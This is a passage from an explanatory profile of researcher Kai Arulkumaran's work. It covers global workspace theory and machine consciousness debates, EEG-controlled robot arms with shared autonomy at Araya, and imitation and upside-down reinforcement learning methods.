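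Dossa and colleagues claim that their agent has the four workspace properties, but they don't claim that it is conscious. Its success rate is poor evidence for or against consciousness. The baseline, which had no workspace, performed about as well when given enough memory, so success on this task doesn't even show that an agent has a workspace.

The indicators themselves are slightly better evidence, but, as *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) explains, Butlin and colleagues took computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This is the view that consciousness depends on doing the right computations, whatever the system is made of. Someone who rejects it has little reason to be persuaded by a list of computational properties.

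The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to inferring experience from ability. In Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, he says, "Just because a system acts smart doesn't mean it feels anything." Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory, raised a related challenge in a 2024 lecture listed in the University of Glasgow's *ARC Consciousness Symposium*. He asked whether a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a human would experience sights and sounds as people do, and held that only a theory grounded in experience itself could answer in a principled way. His theory holds that experience depends on physical cause and effect inside the system, so two machines could do the same things while only one of them had experiences.

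Functionalists reply that there is nothing further to find. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, write that information entering the workspace is what people call being conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less". But this will persuade only people who already accept that explaining the function explains the experience. Juliani and colleagues make a more limited claim in the 2022 paper. They say people may never know much about experience in machines, and that for the purposes of intelligence it may not matter.

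The 2024 agent does not meet even Dehaene and Naccache's standard. They require a conscious machine to make information globally available and to monitor itself, for example by detecting its own errors and modelling what it does and does not know. Dossa and colleagues did not build in any self-monitoring.

### What later work adds

Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, tested something close to the pairing of a workspace with an internal model. Their agent had to move a shape to the centre of an image and turn it upright. It learned partly by "dreaming", or practising on predictions made inside the workspace. It performed well after about 20,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for similar agents that dreamed without a workspace. It also kept working when the researchers removed either the images or the numerical description of the shape, while the agents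 without a workspace failed.

This supports the 2022 prediction that the two functions work well together, but only in one simple environment. The final score was slightly below that of a standard dreaming agent, and the researchers had pretrained the workspace on separate data. During the task, the workspace combined its two inputs in fixed, equal proportions, so it lacked the competition for entry that is central to GWT. Maytié and colleagues take no position on whether the theory is right about consciousness.

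The most important new evidence comes from language models. Dossa and colleagues had written that transformers lack the overall structure of a system with a global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nonetheless developed something similar in training. They looked for internal patterns that represent what the model is ready to put into words, and showed that it also uses them for reasoning. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read a Spanish text, it named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish. According to Anthropic, a model that couldn't use these patterns still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

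That supports the 2022 paper's central claim better than the 2024 experiment does, because removing the workspace impaired flexible reasoning in a very capable system. It also weakens the case for building in a workspace by hand, since this one emerged without anyone designing it. The model only partly resembles the brain, because it broadcasts information from earlier layers to later ones in a single pass, without the brain's feedback loops. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

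Assessments of whole systems remain inconclusive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Butlin and colleagues judged no existing system to be a strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met many of their indicators. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined a range of theories and found that the evidence was against language models from 2024 being conscious, though not decisively.

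In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious. These run from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how they read the evidence and which kind of theory they favour. They stress that the figures show how sensitive the estimates are to assumptions and are not a measured range. They also say that many proposed signs of consciousness, such as models of the world and of oneself, are features that general intelligence would probably need anyway, which is close to the 2022 paper's conclusion. If so, more capable systems will tend to show more of these signs, whether or not they feel anything.

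### His own views

Arulkumaran has made no known public statement of his own on machine consciousness, general intelligence, AI risk or the moral status of AI. The notes to his TalkRL interview list nothing on these subjects. Juliani gave the talk at the Consciousness Club Tokyo seminar on the 2022 paper. Arulkumaran helped conceive, analyse and write the 2024 study, so he had a large part in its argument, but its conclusions are those of five authors.

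## How has his team at Araya let people control robots with brain signals?

In his September 2024 RIKEN AIP talk, Arulkumaran described the aim of general-purpose AI for brain-robot interfaces. In all the systems his team has built towards that aim, a person chooses what should happen and the robot works out the movements. With the latest system, 18 healthy people used their gaze and imagined arm movements to have a robot arm bring them a drink, and nearly every step succeeded. The brain signal is used only to choose between two actions, and users can correct that choice with their eyes.

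### What EEG can and can't control

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, so it needs no surgery, but the signal is noisy. A decoder may need several seconds of signal to guess whether someone is imagining a left or a right movement, while a robot arm needs new instructions many times a second. In *A comparison of visual and auditory EEG interfaces for robot multi-stage task control*, Arulkumaran, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2024) add that steering an arm this way would be mentally exhausting.

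According to *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control at individual finger level*, other researchers have used EEG to control a robotic arm directly, making it reach for and grasp objects. Implanted electrodes allow finer control but require surgery.

Araya's team uses *shared autonomy*, in which the person sets the goal and the robot handles the details. In the 2024 study, seven volunteers directed an arm to open a drawer and put away a cup, spoon or bottle. The interface displayed or spoke the options in random order, and a decoder looked for the brain's response about 300 milliseconds after the option the user wanted. It picked correctly 23% of the time with the visual interface and 25% with the spoken one. The researchers had added blank options to make six, so chance was 17%, and no user did significantly better than chance. The robot completed 65% of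 its own steps.

### One drink, step by step

Zhang and colleagues changed both halves of the system. The user sits beside a robot arm, wearing an EEG cap and an augmented reality headset that adds labels to their view of the room. The brain signal now comes from *motor imagery*, or imagining a movement, which changes the brain's rhythms differently for left and right.

The decoder first has to learn each user's signals. In 48 trials of four seconds each, the user imagines either pushing something away with the left arm, which stands for "Place", or pulling it closer with the right hand, which stands for "Use". Software splits the EEG into six frequency bands and extracts four patterns from each, and a classifier learns to tell left from right from those 24 numbers. To get a drink, the user then goes through these steps:

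1. The user looks at the mug for three seconds. An object-recognition model identifies it, and its name appears in the headset.
2. "Place" appears to the left of the mug and "Use" to the right. The user imagines pulling with the right hand. The decoder classifies the incoming EEG repeatedly and settles on an action when it gets the same answer three times in a row.
3. The headset displays the chosen command for five seconds. If it is wrong, the user looks away and the system sends the opposite command.
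4. The robot picks up the mug and brings it close to the user's face, which takes about 18 seconds.
5. The user makes another selection, this time imagining a push, and the robot puts the mug in a dish rack.

The robot's policy is a version of π0.5, a publicly available model that builds on a network trained on images and text and outputs robot movements. To adapt it, one person steered the arm through 410 examples of nine tasks, producing about 90 minutes of data. The policy takes in three camera images and the gripper's position, plans 25 small movements, carries out the first 10 in 0.8 seconds, and plans again. A separate controller keeps the arm from getting too close to the user. The policy also estimates its progress, so the robot can stop when it has finished. It can't detect failure, so the robot resets after 40 seconds regardless.

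### How well the augmented reality system worked

The 18 participants were healthy adults with an average age of 32, and about half considered themselves experienced with brain-computer interfaces. They practiced for up to five minutes before doing three tasks.

| Task | Successful robot actions | Average total time | Time the robot spent on its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink from a mug, then put it in the rack | 36 of 38 | 112 s | 39 s |
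| Open a drawer, put a spoon in, close it | 54 of 54 | 132 s | 45 s |
| Open an oven, put a plate in, close it | 54 of 54 | 116 s | 46 s |

The two failures happened when the robot was putting the mug away, and the users sent the command again. The robot's actions took up little more than a third of the total time, so a faster arm would help less than a faster interface.

These success rates measure the robot's performance, not the decoding of brain signals. On calibration data, the decoder's accuracy averaged 70% and ranged from 60% to 94% across users. During the tasks, accuracy rose to 86%, partly because the system waited for three matching answers in a row. If each answer were independent and right 70% of the time, the first run of three would be right about 89% of the time. But successive answers probably rely on overlapping stretches of EEG, so the real gain should be smaller.

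The other part comes from looking away, which makes the 86% hard to interpret. With only two options, even if the decoder chose at random, a user could get every command right by looking away whenever the wrong one appeared. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking could have handled every input. They used several kinds of input because earlier research suggested that this improves performance and reduces workload. But they didn't test gaze alone, so it is unclear how much the EEG contributed.

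Participants rated the system's usability at 76.9 out of 100, which counts as "good". Their lowest rating, 68, was for using it without help. The workload was mostly mental, and some found it uncomfortable to wear the cap and headset together.

The most important limit is that no participant had a motor impairment. Research elsewhere provides some evidence that shared autonomy can help people who do. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, describes an EEG system that Lee and others built with an AI "copilot". A paralysed participant couldn't complete a robot-arm task without the copilot, but succeeded 93% of the time with it. That was one person using a different system, so the result is weak evidence of how Araya's would perform.

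### How much should the robot do by itself?

In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), including Arulkumaran, compared three ways of dividing work between people and robots. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each with a wheeled robot, and had 10 minutes to serve themselves the right food and drink. One robot could fetch only food and the other only drinks, so at the first two levels a user had to ask to borrow their partner's robot.

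The software grew out of a test platform that Yoshida, Dossa and colleagues described in *A multi-user multi-robot multi-goal multi-device human-robot interaction manipulation benchmark* (2025). In their 50-person study, users did worse with an eye tracker and muscle sensor than with a mouse and keyboard or gamepads. Gaze control is therefore mainly attractive for people who can't use their hands.

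| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around | User steers by gaze | User looks at a destination | Robot decides |
| Choosing an item | Gaze | Gaze | Motor imagery |
| Choosing an action | Motor imagery | Motor imagery | Fixed in advance |
| After a failed grasp | User repeats the command | Robot retries once, then the user repeats the command | Robot keeps trying |
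| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time when successful | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

At every level, users could clench their jaw to reverse a wrong motor-imagery choice. Assisted teleoperation was clearly the least successful, and 10 of the 15 pairs ran out of time. Even this level didn't involve steering the robot's hand directly, which the researchers considered "prohibitively difficult" for such a range of tasks.

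Full automation was by far the fastest, and participants generally preferred it. They also found it easier to use and less work. But it depended heavily on the decoder, which was right only 59% of the time on calibration data. No pair ran out of time at this level, so all five failures must have come from serving a wrong item. Each pair had to make four correct choices, two meals and two drinks. If every choice has a 90% chance of being right after corrections, all four will be right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), close to the observed rate.

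The difference between 12 and 10 successful pairs is too small to establish that shared autonomy is more reliable. Users also chose items by gaze under shared autonomy but by motor imagery under full automation, so the comparison changed two things at once. Douglas and colleagues note that full automation might have done better with gaze.

They also suggest that people with severe impairments may value control more than their healthy participants did. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Participants tended to feel more in control with shared autonomy than with full automation, though the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065).

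### How does this compare with NOIR 2.0?

A Stanford system relies more on brain signals. With the first version, *NOIR* (2023), users directed robots through 20 household activities. Kim, Wang and colleagues improved on it in *NOIR 2.0*, a 2024 workshop paper that they released in November 2025.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 healthy people | 1 healthy person |
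| Choosing an object | Look at it for 3 s | Concentrate on its flickering image for 10 s |
| Choosing an action | 2 options, 86% correct after corrections | 4 options, 61% correct |
| Choosing the exact spot | Robot decides | User moves a cursor by motor imagery |
| Robot actions per task | 2 or 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Average time per task | About 2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

Each object flickers at its own rate, and that rate appears in the user's EEG when they concentrate on the object. This method identified the right object 88% of the time.

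Araya's much shorter times are hard to compare with Stanford's because the tasks are different and Araya's users specify less. The Stanford times also cover only successful runs, and the participant sometimes needed a second attempt. The accuracy figures aren't comparable either, because guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four. The Araya decoder scored 70% on calibration data with two options, so 61% with four may reflect better decoding.

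NOIR 2.0 can also learn a user's habits. After one demonstration, a vision-language model proposes the next object and action, and its proposals were right 83% of the time during tasks. Using them shortened two of the three tasks but lengthened the third, pouring tea, from 8.9 to 12.6 minutes. The test had only one participant, so it can't establish whether either result is typical.

### Did his research on learning methods go into the robots?

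At Araya, Arulkumaran has also worked on general methods for training agents. One is upside-down RL, where the agent is given a target return and a number of steps to earn it in. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed it in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. If a recorded robot arm touched a cup on step 12 and earned a reward of 1, whatever it did on step 5 becomes an example of how to earn 1 within eight steps. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the return it still has to earn, and one from the steps it has left.

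To improve, the agent needs a target return higher than it usually achieves. In *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, Arulkumaran and colleagues picked this target at random between the average return of the agent's best attempts and one standard deviation above it. If those attempts averaged 200 points with a standard deviation of 30, the agent would aim for 200 to 230 points, then train on the outcome. In a companion paper, *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) showed that agents could also follow commands about how the return should relate to a given number. Both papers used only very simple tasks.

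The other project compared seven imitation learning methods on four simulated robots. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) gave each method the same tuning budget. Several were *adversarial*, meaning that one network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns to fool it. This can make training unstable.

The best method overall, generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), avoids that contest. It rewards an action by

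average similarity to the expert's behaviour − average similarity to the agent's own behaviour

so an action that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second earns 0.3. Plain behavioural cloning had the highest score on two robots and GMMIL on the other two. But behavioural cloning came last on one of GMMIL's two, a walking robot, and GMMIL needed over 10 GB of memory, about ten times as much as any other method. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

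The block-sorting robots followed hard-coded movements. The others learned by supervised imitation of human demonstrations, which is closest to behavioural cloning. The 2024 arm used 60 demonstrations in total, the kitchen robots 70 per task and the augmented reality system 410. Araya's "Reinforcement Learning team" did not train these robots by trial and error, and it doesn't report using upside-down RL or GMMIL in any of the systems. Douglas and colleagues chose imitation for the kitchen because conventional planning would need an accurate model of everything in it.

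Behavioural cloning's weakness in unfamiliar situations may have affected the kitchen robots. They completed 84% of their actions under full automation but 72% under assisted teleoperation, a gap that Douglas and colleagues attribute to users sometimes nudging the base out of position by accident. However, the robots completed only 76% under shared autonomy, where they parked themselves as they did under full automation, so some of the gap is probably due to chance.
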